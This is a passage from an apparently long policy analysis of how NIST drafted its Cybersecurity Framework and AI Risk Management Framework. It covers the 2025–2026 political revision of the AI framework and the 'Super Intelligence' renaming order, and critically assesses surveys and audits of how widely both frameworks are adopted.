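NIST credits version 1.0 to more than 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments. GAO identified 2,082 individuals who had responded to NIST's requests or registered for a workshop, so NIST's total probably counts some people more than once. Participants included owners of critical infrastructure, large companies, trade associations, federal agencies and universities.

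GAO sent all of them a survey in August 2015, and 252 replied. Their answers were favourable:

- 170 of 187 workshop attendees thought the workshops very or somewhat effective at involving industry.
- 186 of 251 were satisfied with their chances to give feedback.
- 119 of 202 agreed that NIST had adequately reflected their comments, and 12 disagreed. The other 71 were neutral or had no opinion.

The survey had a response rate of 12%, and GAO warned that these results applied only to those who replied. People who cared enough about the framework to answer may also have liked it more than those who did not reply. The survey covered only participants, so it does not show what people who did not participate would have wanted.

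Some of those absentees had a great deal at stake. The order told the government to seek advice from parties including infrastructure owners, industry councils, agencies, universities and outside experts. It did not list consumer groups, although anyone could comment. A patient whose medical records end up for sale has little reason to read a draft framework, and no employer to pay for a three-day workshop in San Diego. The drafting involved many of those who would pay for the safeguards but few of the people who bear the losses that firms escape.

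NIST gave small firms some access to the process by webcasting the in-person workshops and holding a session in North Carolina for small and medium-sized businesses. But these firms may have needed a different kind of document. In 2022, commenters asked for more help with implementation more than 500 times.

The public documents are also incomplete. They include the companies' letters but no comparable record of what government agencies said to each other. NIST had to consult the NSA, and press reports in September 2013 said the NSA might have put a secret weakness into an encryption method that NIST had approved. EPIC asked NIST to explain the NSA's role in the framework.

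### The case that NIST only catalogued existing practice

According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of the order said it offered little more than existing processes. That is mostly true of the framework's contents. The subcategory on keeping an inventory of devices refers to entries in six existing documents, including ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's own SP 800-53. A company that already met one of them learned of no new safeguard. Common practices are also not always good ones. One respondent in 2013 suggested that "best practices" might simply be the ones people repeat most often.

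The White House's *Cybersecurity* page on the order describes NIST's task as identifying existing standards and practices and building them into a framework, so cataloguing was what NIST was asked to do. In 2013 a manager could not easily tell that entries in six documents dealt with the same thing. NIST found respondents using "security requirement", "security measure" and "security control" interchangeably, and had to choose one term before it could compare their answers. Supporters valued the framework because it gave people with different backgrounds a common, non-technical way to discuss security, which is the benefit the coordination theory predicts.

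The reply works for subjects like device inventories, where the practice existed and only a common language was missing. It is weaker for privacy and measurement, where there were few existing practices to catalogue. NIST adopted the companies' narrow text on privacy and left measurement unresolved for a decade.

### What made the job easier in 2013

Respondents named ISO/IEC 27001, SP 800-53 and a list of 20 critical controls from the SANS Institute, a security training body. Electricity companies already had mandatory rules. NIST could point to these documents instead of writing new safeguards.

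NIST could also consult an established profession. Large companies employed people whose job was to answer questions like NIST's, and these professionals agreed on a good deal. For example, 146 of the 243 responses discussed keeping office computers separate from the systems that run plants and machinery, which NIST called the single most referenced best practice.

The failed bills probably also helped, because companies that had opposed them had a reason to show that a voluntary approach could work, especially while regulators were still comparing their rules with the draft. That fits the theory that firms cooperate to avoid a law, though nobody asked participants about their motives. The pressure eased in 2014, when the administration reviewed the rules of three departments and agencies and concluded that existing requirements and voluntary partnerships could manage the risk. Critics had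 warned that the order might make a law less likely, and the one law later passed on the framework kept it voluntary.

The one-year deadline made the work go faster. NIST took at least twice as long over each revision, although it already had a text to start from. A deadline also makes people more likely to adopt what they already agree on. When NIST announced in January 2014 that it was dropping Appendix B, it had four weeks left to publish, and Pearson's replacement was ready to use.

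## How the AI Risk Management Framework was written and why it is being rewritten

In 2013 NIST could build the CSF from standards that companies already followed, but it had much less to work with for AI. The two main international standards on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, came out in February and December 2023, after NIST had finished its AI framework. Its staff therefore had to decide what made an AI system trustworthy before they could list what an organisation should do to achieve that. They used the CSF's method of workshops, published drafts and comments. The revision now under way began when the White House instructed NIST to remove certain subjects.

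### The mandate

The CSF began with an executive order, which a later president could have withdrawn. Congress itself ordered the AI framework. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act formed part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021 when the Senate joined the House in overriding President Trump's veto. (His objections had nothing to do with AI.)

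The Act gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework with public and private organisations, and told it to update the text periodically. Congress wanted ways to assess whether AI systems are trustworthy, ways to reduce their risks, and common definitions of the qualities that make a system trustworthy. Its list of those qualities included safety, privacy, security, fairness and bias. NIST could not require anyone to use particular products. The mention of fairness and bias attracted little notice then, but it now limits how much material NIST can delete.

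### Eighteen months of drafting

Almost seven of NIST's 24 months passed before it asked for public input. The following steps came next, most of which appear in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop, for which NIST summarised the responses in advance |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper, open to comment |
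| March 2022 | First draft, then a second workshop on 29–31 March |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft |
| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 |

The final text came out 25 days after the deadline.

The concept paper let people object to the framework's structure before NIST had written the detail. It proposed four functions, Map, Measure, Manage and Govern, which all remained in version 1.0. Commenters had more effect on how the framework describes trustworthiness. In the first draft, NIST sorted the qualities of a trustworthy system into technical characteristics such as accuracy, "socio-technical" ones such as privacy, and guiding principles, which were fairness, accountability and transparency. The second draft, which NIST said reflected the feedback it had received, replaced the three groups with a single list of seven characteristics. Version 1.0 keeps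 that list. NIST wants a system to work accurately and dependably, be safe, withstand attacks and failures, be open enough for outsiders to hold someone responsible, produce results that people can understand, protect privacy, and treat people fairly.

The change matters because a company can agree with a guiding principle and do nothing about it. Once fairness was in the same list as reliability and security, organisations were expected to evaluate and document it under the Measure function.

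In 2022, Anthony Barrett and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, urged NIST to include catastrophic risks in its assessments, along with the misuse of AI systems and uses their makers never intended. Under version 1.0, development and deployment should stop safely where catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation has the risks under control. NIST did not credit this provision to any commenter, so the researchers' influence on it is plausible but unconfirmed. The provision is also weak in practice, because the organisation that wants to deploy the system decides whether the risk is catastrophic.

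Companies got the flexibility they generally ask for. NIST describes the framework as voluntary, applicable to every sector and kind of use, and "rights-preserving", a term more typical of letters from civil liberties groups. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, later told the White House that it valued being able to assess its own risks for its own uses. The same flexibility makes one company's CSF score hard to compare with another's.

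The 2013 order did not mention consumer groups, but for the AI framework NIST also directly approached non-profit organisations representing civil society and consumers, in the United States and abroad. The total of more than 240 contributing organisations does not show how many were of this kind, or whether a charity's brief comments carried as much weight as a software company's long involvement.

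### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

NIST put much of the practical advice in a separate online Playbook, whose first complete version appeared on 30 March 2023. It suggests actions and documents for each of the framework's subcategories. For example, subcategory Govern 1.1 calls on an organisation to understand, manage and document its legal obligations concerning AI, and the Playbook suggests how staff might do so. Users can follow whichever suggestions suit them. Because the Playbook is separate, NIST can change the advice without reopening the framework, much as it can update the CSF's informative references.

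The Playbook did little to help with chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the last workshop and eight weeks before version 1.0 appeared. In June 2023 NIST formed a public working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and more than 2,500 people joined. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI.

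NIST cut the profile from 13 risks and more than 400 actions in the April 2024 draft to 12 risks and about 200 actions in the final version of July 2024. The risks include help with making biological or chemical weapons, confident false statements, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. The shorter list is easier to use, but it is still a lot for an organisation with a small staff to work through on top of the framework itself.

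President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but NIST was still offering the profile on its website in 2026. The framework was based on an Act of Congress, so an incoming president could not simply cancel it, though he could direct the agency that wrote it.

### What the White House told NIST to remove

On 23 July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of more than 90 recommended policies, instructed NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

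The administration presented this as a matter of free speech. It argued that AI will profoundly influence how people educate their children, do their jobs and consume media, so developers should build it with freedom of expression in mind and government policy should not interfere. It also wanted the AI that federal agencies buy to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". That June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade NIST's AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), he had similarly complained in the department's announcement of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He was referring to the institute, but NIST reports to him.

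The free-speech argument is stronger than it first appears, because a voluntary framework can gain force when government agencies rely on it. NIST helps agencies use the AI RMF to carry out White House rules on their own AI, so a company that hopes to sell to those agencies has a reason to follow the framework. If the framework encouraged the company to suppress statements that officials regard as misinformation, the government would be influencing speech without passing a law. The White House did not explain this mechanism or give an example of a company that had restricted lawful speech because of the AI RMF.

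The argument is hard to apply to this framework because version 1.0 contains little about speech. Most of the material on false information is in the Generative AI Profile, which the White House did not name.

| Subject | Closest material in version 1.0 | Closest material in the Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No category of its own | A risk called "information integrity" |
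| Diversity, equity and inclusion | A Govern category on workforce diversity, and outcomes that call for diverse teams | A risk covering harmful bias and homogenisation, which overlaps only in part |
| Climate change | A Measure outcome on the environmental impact of training and running models | A risk called "environmental impacts" |

NIST could carry out the instruction by rewriting a few passages, or it could interpret the instruction more broadly. The executive summary of version 1.0 warns that AI systems without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and it counts the planet among the things AI can harm. Neither passage names diversity programmes or climate change, but an official anxious to comply might delete both. Removing all mention of bias would be harder to justify, because Congress listed bias among the subjects the framework has to define.

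The deletions would affect some users more than others. Fair-lending law requires a bank to test its lending for discrimination whatever NIST writes, but a firm with no such duty might only have thought to check its system for bias because the framework suggested it.

### A revision without a request for information

NIST had planned to wait to revise the framework until people had "several years of experience" with it and researchers had advanced the field. Version 1.0 provided for a review, with formal input from the AI community, no later than 2028. NIST also promised in *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) to work with users on measuring whether the framework improved AI systems. The White House told NIST to revise the framework two and a half years after publication, and cited no finding about how well it had worked.

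NIST began the latest CSF revision with a public request for information and published a summary of the replies. For the AI RMF revision, the White House chose the subjects first, and NIST has announced no request for information, workshop or draft on its public pages.

NIST had the means to consult the public. At a briefing for its outside advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) reported about 400 submissions to a request for information on the security of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It was also taking comments on draft guidelines for testing AI models. In May it held a workshop on managing AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people took part. The Action Plan had prompted that work too, so an instruction from the White House does not by itself rule out an open process.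 ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026) reported that in October NIST opened a draft of an unrelated security handbook to comment, more than two years after asking for suggestions.

Officials may have seen little to discuss. If the task is to delete references that the White House has already named, a request for information would bring in hundreds of letters that NIST could not act on. That explanation works only for a narrow revision, and there is a good case for a broad one. In his talk *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, Schlenoff (2026), the head of NIST's AI standards division, warned that governance approaches designed for AI that makes predictions are "brittle" when applied to agents, and said that no consensus standards for agents exist yet. An agent can send money or alter files before anyone has reviewed its decision,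 and the framework, which NIST drafted mostly before ChatGPT, gives little guidance on that risk. NIST would normally seek many opinions on how to address it.

NIST has also changed how it describes the revision. In the March briefing, it placed the revised framework among resources that would "advance Administration priorities", while its laboratory still calls itself a neutral convener of organizations with disparate views. The two descriptions are compatible if the administration wants a framework that everyone can use, but hard to reconcile if it wants to forbid certain subjects. Schlenoff summarised the purpose of the AI RMF as promoting "effective and reliable AI", where NIST had written "trustworthy and responsible" in 2023. This is weak evidence of how the text will change, since it comes from one slide and NIST's programme page still uses "trustworthy".

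NIST also has a new director, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, who took office on 30 June 2026. He also took temporary charge of CAISI after its head resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither change has an announced connection with the AI RMF, which belongs to a different part of NIST from CAISI, but Raman will be responsible for any new version.

By early December 2026 NIST had not announced a finished revision of the AI RMF. In August the online edition still carried the notice "A revised version is in progress". Some websites describe a published version 2.0, but NIST's own pages contradict them, and organisations should still be using the January 2023 text.

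### The associations' letter

With no comment period to respond to, the framework's corporate users wrote to Lutnick. BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026), a statement by the Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, lists ten signatories to the letter of 12 February 2026. They include the American Bankers Association (ABA) and groups representing carmakers, wireless carriers, cable companies and consumer electronics firms. (The ABA's own report mentions itself, BSA and seven others, which makes nine.)

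The associations wanted Lutnick to "preserve the framework's core structure and functions". Their main reason, as the coordination theory would predict, was that the framework gives companies a common language. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they also praised it for working across jurisdictions in the United States and abroad, and pointed out that companies had "invested heavily" in implementing it.

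The same month, a partnership headed by the US Treasury, with executives from more than 100 financial institutions, finished one product of that investment, a Financial Services AI RMF. According to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, it keeps NIST's four functions and adds 230 controls under them, numbered to match NIST's entries. For example, under Govern 1.1, NIST's entry on legal obligations, Govern 1.1.1 covers building laws and contracts into a bank's procedures, and Govern 1.1.3 covers checking that its AI systems comply. Govern 6.1.1 covers the choice of outside suppliers.

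If NIST deleted Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, and renumbered the later ones, Govern 6 would become Govern 5, and every bank that had built the numbers into its software, contracts and audit files would have to change them. NIST can avoid this by leaving a gap in the numbering, as it did when it moved outcomes around in CSF 2.0. Merging or renaming the functions would be far more disruptive, because the 230 controls are organized around them.

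In the letter, the associations accepted that the Commerce Department was preparing "targeted modifications" to fit the administration's agenda. The passages that BSA and the ABA published contain no request to keep the material on diversity, misinformation or the environment. In the opening lines, as BSA printed them, the signatories applauded the department's efforts to spur AI adoption and presented the framework as a means to that end. This was sensible lobbying, since Lutnick was unlikely to be persuaded by an appeal to the previous administration's values. The letter is therefore evidence of support for the framework's structure, but not of whether companies would miss the rest.

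Several companies had praised the framework a year earlier, when the White House collected suggestions for the Action Plan. Schlenoff quoted IBM's view that American diplomacy on AI should keep using the AI RMF to align allies' policies with those of the United States. PepsiCo credited it with persuading other countries to adopt similar approaches. NIST chose these quotations for a talk about its own achievements, so they are a poor guide to overall opinion. But the government could lose this influence abroad, because allies who adopted the framework believing its authors were neutral may be less willing to follow a version that changes with the party in power.

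NIST is still building on the 2023 text while the revision continues. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which is meant to help operators choose risk-management practices when they use AI. NIST has gone back to publishing an early sketch before the full text, as it did with the AI RMF in 2021. The framework may change while operators are helping to write the profile.

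### A new name for the technology

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 directly affects the framework's vocabulary. It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in reports, websites and policy documents, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Trump's stated reason was that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they coined the older term. The newspaper gave a second motive, to improve the technology's reputation at a time when 71% of respondents in one poll wanted stricter guardrails.

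NIST began to comply within a day. Its laboratory's programme page became the page of an "SI Program", but the contact address still belonged to the "NIST AI RMF Team". The general topic page took the title "Super intelligence" but kept "AI Risk Management Framework" in its menu. Version 1.0 can keep its name because the order exempts historical documents, but the order would cover a new version as a new report.

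NIST would then have to explain a title that means something else to most specialists. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every field, as Business Today noted in its report on the order. A framework for managing the risks of super intelligence would seem to a reader in Brussels or Tokyo to cover such machines, not software that screens job applications. The 2021 Act still uses "artificial intelligence", as do the ISO/IEC standards with which NIST tries to align its framework. Trump has asked his science adviser to propose a statutory definition of the new term and amendments to existing laws, but only Congress can enact them. Users can add the new term to a glossary, but the change is still an odd one to make to a document whose main attraction is a shared vocabulary.

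### How much the users can protect

A pessimist would say this shows how fragile a framework is when a government agency controls the text. After 18 months of open drafting, a single White House recommendation was enough to reopen it, and the contributors had no vote to prevent that. A future president could restore the deleted subjects and remove others. Companies that expect this will hesitate to build on any part of the text that either party dislikes.

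But elected governments have a fair claim to control what their agencies publish. No voter chose the 240 organisations, and NIST alone decided which of their suggestions to accept. Someone who thought the 2023 text had taken sides on a political question would regard the instruction as a correction. The White House asking for changes is less of a problem than NIST not letting anyone outside government respond to them in public. When companies defeated the CSF's privacy appendix in 2014, NIST published their letters and announced its reason, so the losing side could see what had happened.

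On an optimistic reading, companies' investment in the framework makes it hard to destroy. The administration revoked Biden's AI order but asked only for deletions from the AI RMF. More than 16 months later, the 2023 text remains in place, and banks have built 230 controls on its functions. Users who disliked a new version could keep using the old one, since it is free and nobody can take away their copies. If users split between the two versions, they would lose some of the benefit of a common language, which gives NIST a reason to keep the changes small.

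The delay proves little, because NIST may be responding to the letter, working on AI agents, waiting for the new terminology to settle, or short of staff. The Act of Congress also explains why the framework survived in 2025, even if its users did nothing to help.

Both readings are probably right about different parts of the text. Companies have invested in the framework's four functions, numbering and voluntary character, and have organised to defend them. Nobody funds a similar defence of the passages on environmental harm or biased decisions, because most of the people who would suffer those harms don't use the framework and have no systems to rewrite. The passages on bias have more protection than those on the environment because Congress wrote bias into the Act.

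Some of the work may continue under other names. In May 2026, NIST dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the new groups include one on risks and impacts and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The consortium has published no records of its meetings, so outsiders cannot judge what those groups do.

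The revised text will settle part of the argument. If NIST keeps the functions and removes only the passages on diversity, misinformation and the environment, users will have protected what they invested in and little more. If it also drops fairness from the seven characteristics, political control will have reached the part of the framework that organisations use to decide what to measure, contrary to the wording of the Act. NIST still has time to issue a public draft, which would let users and others object before either happens.

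## What surveys and audits show about adoption

Organisations don't have to register to use the CSF or the AI RMF, so anyone who wants to know how many use them has to ask. The answer depends on how "adoption" is defined. An organisation might have read the framework, used its terms in meetings and supplier questionnaires, written a current and a target profile, or put working safeguards in place, and only the last of these makes a network harder to attack.

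NIST chose not to define "adoption". For a 2018 audit, its officials told GAO that people involved in the drafting had worried that the framework would look like a regulation, and that a definition might stop organisations from tailoring it. They also said some organisations had reported adopting the CSF in as little as six hours. The University of Chicago division assessed the risks in 23 departments before it set its target. A survey with only the question "do you use the CSF?" would count each of these organisations as one user.

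### How the definition changes the count

The US Department of Energy polled 145 cybersecurity experts from 77 energy companies about the CSF and the department's own Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, a self-assessment tool that the department has mapped to the CSF. According to GAO, 59% of respondents used both, 23% used only the department's model and 12% used only the CSF. Adoption of the CSF is therefore 71% if we count everyone who named it, and 94% if we also count those who used only the department's model. Some companies supplied more than one expert, so a large firm may be counted several times.

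The defence industry shows how much measured adoption can depend on the definition. In 2018, industry representatives said that companies generally had not fully implemented the CSF because they were following the Pentagon's acquisition rules instead. Two years later, GAO credited the Department of Defense with having a way to measure adoption. The department had mapped the security requirements behind those rules, NIST SP 800-171, to the functions of the CSF, so it could count following the rules as using the framework. By June 2020, about 95% of contracts, excluding those for off-the-shelf products, included the relevant clause. This could have happened without companies changing anything. The figure is also a share of contracts, not companies, and a clause commits a contractor to the rules without showing that it follows them. The department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the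 department did not consistently track whether contractors complied.

The counts below all appear in GAO's reports as evidence about adoption of the CSF.

| What someone counted | Who was in the count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the framework | Anyone, up to October 2021 | About 1.6 million |
| Contracts with a clause requiring related controls | Defence contracts, June 2020 | About 95% |
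| Firms that said they used the CSF, alone or with other frameworks | 100 small and medium-sized firms that answered a government survey in 2019 | 63 |
| Utilities that went through a voluntary assessment | 264 water utilities eligible for one | 146 |
| Organisations that used every element of the CSF | 12 organisations that GAO interviewed | 6 |
| Average share of the CSF's activities in place | The same 146 water utilities, after two follow-ups | 50% |
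| Average share of the CSF in place | Hospitals that answered a survey, published in 2023 | 70.7% |

Download counts reflect interest rather than adoption, and one person can download a document several times. The hospital figure is the easiest to misquote. It is the share of the framework that responding hospitals said they had in place, about 71%, not the share of hospitals that use it.

### The audits of 2018 and 2020

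The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, water and financial services, and assigns each to one or two of nine lead agencies. GAO has been asking these agencies since 2017 how many organisations in their sectors use the CSF.

In February 2018, GAO reported that none of the nine agencies had measured adoption. The Environmental Protection Agency, which leads on water, said it had no legal authority to collect the information. The Department of Transportation said a survey would need approval under a law that limits federal paperwork. Communications industry representatives made a better objection, that focusing on counting users was a poor use of resources because using the framework is not a proxy for being secure. GAO replied that without a count the agencies could not tell whether their promotion of the framework was working or where to spend limited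 money. Both positions are reasonable, since a count can show whether the promotion reached anyone even if it can't show whether networks are safer.

GAO found a few private surveys. In a 2017 study by a healthcare trade association, 62% of 126 security professionals said their organisations used the CSF. About two-thirds of 53 oil and gas companies said the same in 2015, though only half of those had built it into their corporate security programme. GAO warned against generalising these results to a whole sector because the samples were small, not random, or not drawn from a defined population.

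Researchers at Harvard, Arizona, Indiana and George Washington universities tested a questionnaire on 100 randomly chosen publicly traded companies, and only one replied. The researchers told GAO that companies saw risks in taking part and did not want to invite regulation. If that is right, companies' reasons for not responding are related to the subject of the surveys, and sending the questionnaire to more companies would not make the results representative.

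For its 2020 audit, GAO asked industry groups for lists of organisations that used the CSF, then interviewed 12 of them, one large and one smaller from each of six sectors. The interviews therefore don't measure how common the framework is, but they are some of the best evidence on what using it involves. Six organisations said they used all of it, meaning the list of outcomes, the profiles and the tiers. The other six used parts. Two of those considered themselves users because they followed ISO/IEC 27001, which overlaps with the CSF.

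GAO also asked the 12 organisations how much the framework had improved their security. Four reported great improvement, meaning benefits they would not have had without the CSF, such as a bigger security budget. Six reported some improvement, meaning they had benefited but could have reached the same result without it, and two reported little. So even in a group that industry bodies had put forward as users, only a third credited the CSF with benefits they would not otherwise have had. One of the four said that shared terms had made budget discussions easier and that its budget had grown as a result. An organisation in the middle group said that without the CSF it would have picked another framework.

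### The 2022 audit and a misreading of it

GAO reported in its next audit, published in February 2022, that by November 2021 the lead agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors (defence, water and government facilities), taken first steps in four and done nothing in nine.

One of these three sectors, government facilities, consists largely of federal agencies that a presidential order had required to plan their use of the CSF, so they were not volunteers. The order made these agencies easy to count, but in 2018 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or high risk, in part because they had not adopted elements of the framework.

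The four sectors in the middle group were energy, information technology, transport, and food and agriculture. DHS surveyed small and medium-sized technology firms in late 2019 and received the 100 replies in the table. Many respondents said they also belonged to other sectors that DHS leads, but no sector had more than 40 respondents, and each includes thousands of businesses. Even if DHS had drawn the 100 firms at random, the 63% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. The Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 representatives of food and farming organisations and received too few answers to use. The Department of Transportation received 857 responses but had not finished analysing them.

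Some reporters mistook a lack of data on adoption for a lack of adoption. Insurance Journal's *Most Critical Infrastructure Sectors Haven't Adopted NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2022) said that just three sectors "have adopted" the CSF, but GAO's summary said that agencies "have measured the adoption" in three sectors. Financial services was among the nine sectors where no one had measured adoption, yet its industry council had already written a sector profile based on the CSF, and NIST had named Bank of America and U.S. Bank as users in 2016. The audit does not show whether adoption in the nine sectors was high or low.

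The article also combined two separate findings. It mentioned the four sectors that had taken first steps on adoption and then "the remaining 11 sectors", but the 11 comes from a different audit question, about improvements from using the framework. On that question, the agencies for two sectors had identified improvements, agencies for three had taken first steps, and agencies for the other 11 had nothing to report.

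### The water utilities

The most detailed figures come from the water sector. EPA offered utilities free assessments against a list of activities based on the CSF, and 146 of the 264 eligible utilities completed one assessment and two follow-ups by October 2021. On average, they reported carrying out 38% of the activities at the start and 50% by the second follow-up. GAO and EPA describe this as an increase of about 32%, which is correct relative to the starting figure but sounds larger than a rise of 12 percentage points.

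This is better evidence than a yes-or-no survey, because EPA compared the same utilities on the same list at three points in time. It shows that utilities which accept repeated help report doing more, but not how much of the change was due to the CSF. The utilities had asked for the assessments, and some might have improved anyway. Each also received an action plan and follow-up visits or calls from outside specialists, which a utility that only downloads the framework does not get. GAO attributes the improvements only "in part" to the framework. EPA had no comparison group, and the dashboard of completed activities did not measure whether attackers got in less often.

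The Department of Energy's results were more modest. Of the 57 organisations that answered its questions about using the framework, 12 reported improvements in basic security practices, 11 in managing cyber risk and seven in responding to incidents. In each area, most respondents did not report an improvement, though they had the opportunity to.

### After 2022

By July 2025, GAO had marked eight of the ten recommendations it made to agencies in its 2020 audit as implemented, according to its page on that audit. An agency could satisfy GAO without quantifying the CSF's effects, so this doesn't necessarily mean that most sectors now know what the framework has done for them.

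The Department of Agriculture sent out several requests for information and consulted its sector's representatives, but concluded in January 2025 that the extent of CSF adoption was "unknown" because organisations had little information and were unwilling to share it. GAO closed the recommendation, since the department had at least learned the limits of its data. DHS met the recommendation by publishing a set of cybersecurity performance goals in October 2022, each aligned with a practice in the CSF, and it now measures how far sectors meet those goals. It also reported that organisations enrolled in its vulnerability scanning service had fewer known exploited vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers are already using) on average in June 2023 than in April 2022. The fall is encouraging, but a service that finds such flaws gives its users a direct reason to fix them, whether or not they have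 heard of the CSF.

The Department of Defense reported that security practices improved by an average of 42% among companies that had gone through its assessment more than once. As with the water utilities, companies that return for a second assessment are likely to be the ones that have made changes since the first.

The Treasury remains furthest behind in measuring adoption. It told GAO in 2020 that the financial sector had about 800,000 organisations, too many to survey, and it has no power to make them answer. A random sample of a few thousand would be small enough to survey, but organisations could still refuse to respond. As of February 2025, the Treasury had still not given GAO a date by which it would have a method.

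None of these figures describes version 2.0 of the CSF. The hospital results came out in April 2023, ten months before NIST published version 2.0, and GAO's follow-up tracks advice it gave in 2018 and 2020. To count users of version 2.0, a survey would have to ask whether an organisation uses version 2.0 or 1.1, not just whether it uses the NIST framework.

### The Gartner figures

Articles about the CSF repeatedly cite two figures that NIST published in February 2016 in *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success*. NIST wrote that 30% of American organisations used the framework and projected that 50% would by 2020. It credited both figures to Gartner, an information technology research company, but did not name the Gartner report or describe a sample, a question or a definition of use.

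The figures were then repeated without some of their context. *The Increasing Popularity of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, published by the security software company Tanium, said that over 30% of organisations had adopted the framework "or some portion of it". That wording would include the firms in GAO's interviews that counted ISO/IEC 27001 as use. The 50% figure is a forecast from a decade ago, not a measurement. The government could not check whether the forecast came true, because in November 2019 only two of the nine lead agencies had any method for measuring adoption.

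In a survey from the same period, Dimensional Research questioned 338 American IT and security professionals for Tenable, another security company. According to GAO, 43% said their organisation would have adopted the CSF by the end of 2016. SC Magazine's *10% of large companies do not use any cybersecurity framework* reported that 14% planned to introduce it within 12 months. If the 43% includes those planners, about 29% were already using the CSF, which is close to Gartner's estimate of 30%. But GAO also wrote that adoption in the survey was "as high as 19 percent within one sector". If that was the highest of any sector, the average cannot have been 29%. One of these readings must be wrong, so the survey does not settle whether Gartner's estimate is right. A fair guess is that a fifth to a third of organisations with their own security staff used the CSF in 2016.

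### Surveys of the AI framework

Evidence on the AI RMF comes mostly from research institutes, professional bodies, consultancies and companies that sell AI products. The most widely quoted recent figure is in *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In 2025, 33% of respondents said the AI RMF influenced their responsible-AI practices, compared with 36% for ISO/IEC 42001 and 60% for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

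"Influence" is much weaker than "use". A manager could truthfully tick the box after reading a summary of the AI RMF or receiving a customer's questionnaire that borrowed its headings. The list also mixes a binding law with voluntary documents, which companies pay attention to for very different reasons. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 were new entries in the 2025 results, so the 33% can't be used to tell whether the framework's influence is growing.

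The sample behind the index's figures on organisations is harder to establish. IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, attributes another of these figures, a 17% rise in AI governance jobs, to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes a survey of about 500 organisations from December 2025 to January 2026, whose respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment. The 33% plausibly comes from that survey, though this is unconfirmed. If it does, it describes organisations that already have somebody in charge of AI risk, and the figure for businesses in general would almost certainly be lower.

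*Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI and Agentic AI*, a survey that the Ponemon Institute ran for the software company OpenText, comes closer to measuring use. It found that 43% of respondents' organisations had adopted a risk-based approach to governing AI. Of these respondents, 27% said they used the AI RMF, 30% the ISO framework and 22% both. OpenText gives the total as 72%, but the three percentages add up to 79%, so at least one of the four figures is wrong. If the three percentages are right and do not overlap, 49% of these respondents use the AI RMF, which is about 21% of all respondents. If the 27% already includes those who use both, the share of all respondents is about 12%.

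| Reading of the OpenText survey | Share using the AI RMF |
|---|---|
| Organisations with risk-based AI governance, adding "both" to the AI RMF group | 49% |
| All respondents, on the same reading | 21% |
| All respondents, if the 27% already includes "both" | 12% |

A claim circulates online that 40% to 60% of Fortune 500 companies use the AI RMF. It comes with no survey, sample or question, and no published survey of the Fortune 500 has come to light that supports it, so it is worth nothing as evidence until somebody names a source. The gap between 49% and 12% matters here because quoting the 49% without saying that it leaves out most respondents would give a number in that range, though nothing shows that the claim arose this way. A real survey of the Fortune 500 would have to persuade large public companies to answer, and the four universities' test suggests that this is hard.

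Questions about AI policies are simpler than questions about frameworks, but they also produce conflicting answers. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. ISACA (2026), the professional association for fields such as IT audit, security and privacy, polled more than 3,400 professionals in those fields and found that 25% of organisations had no active AI policy, while 38% had a formal one, up from 28% a year earlier. Roughly a third of organisations therefore fall between a formal policy and none. Whether most organisations govern their use of AI depends on whether that third counts as having a policy.

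In GAO's interviews, organisations explained which parts of a framework they used, but these surveys include no such interviews. The Financial Services AI RMF doesn't show how many banks have applied its 230 controls. The most useful study of the AI RMF would be a small one. It would ask 50 companies that cite the framework to produce their risk assessment for one AI system, and count how many can.

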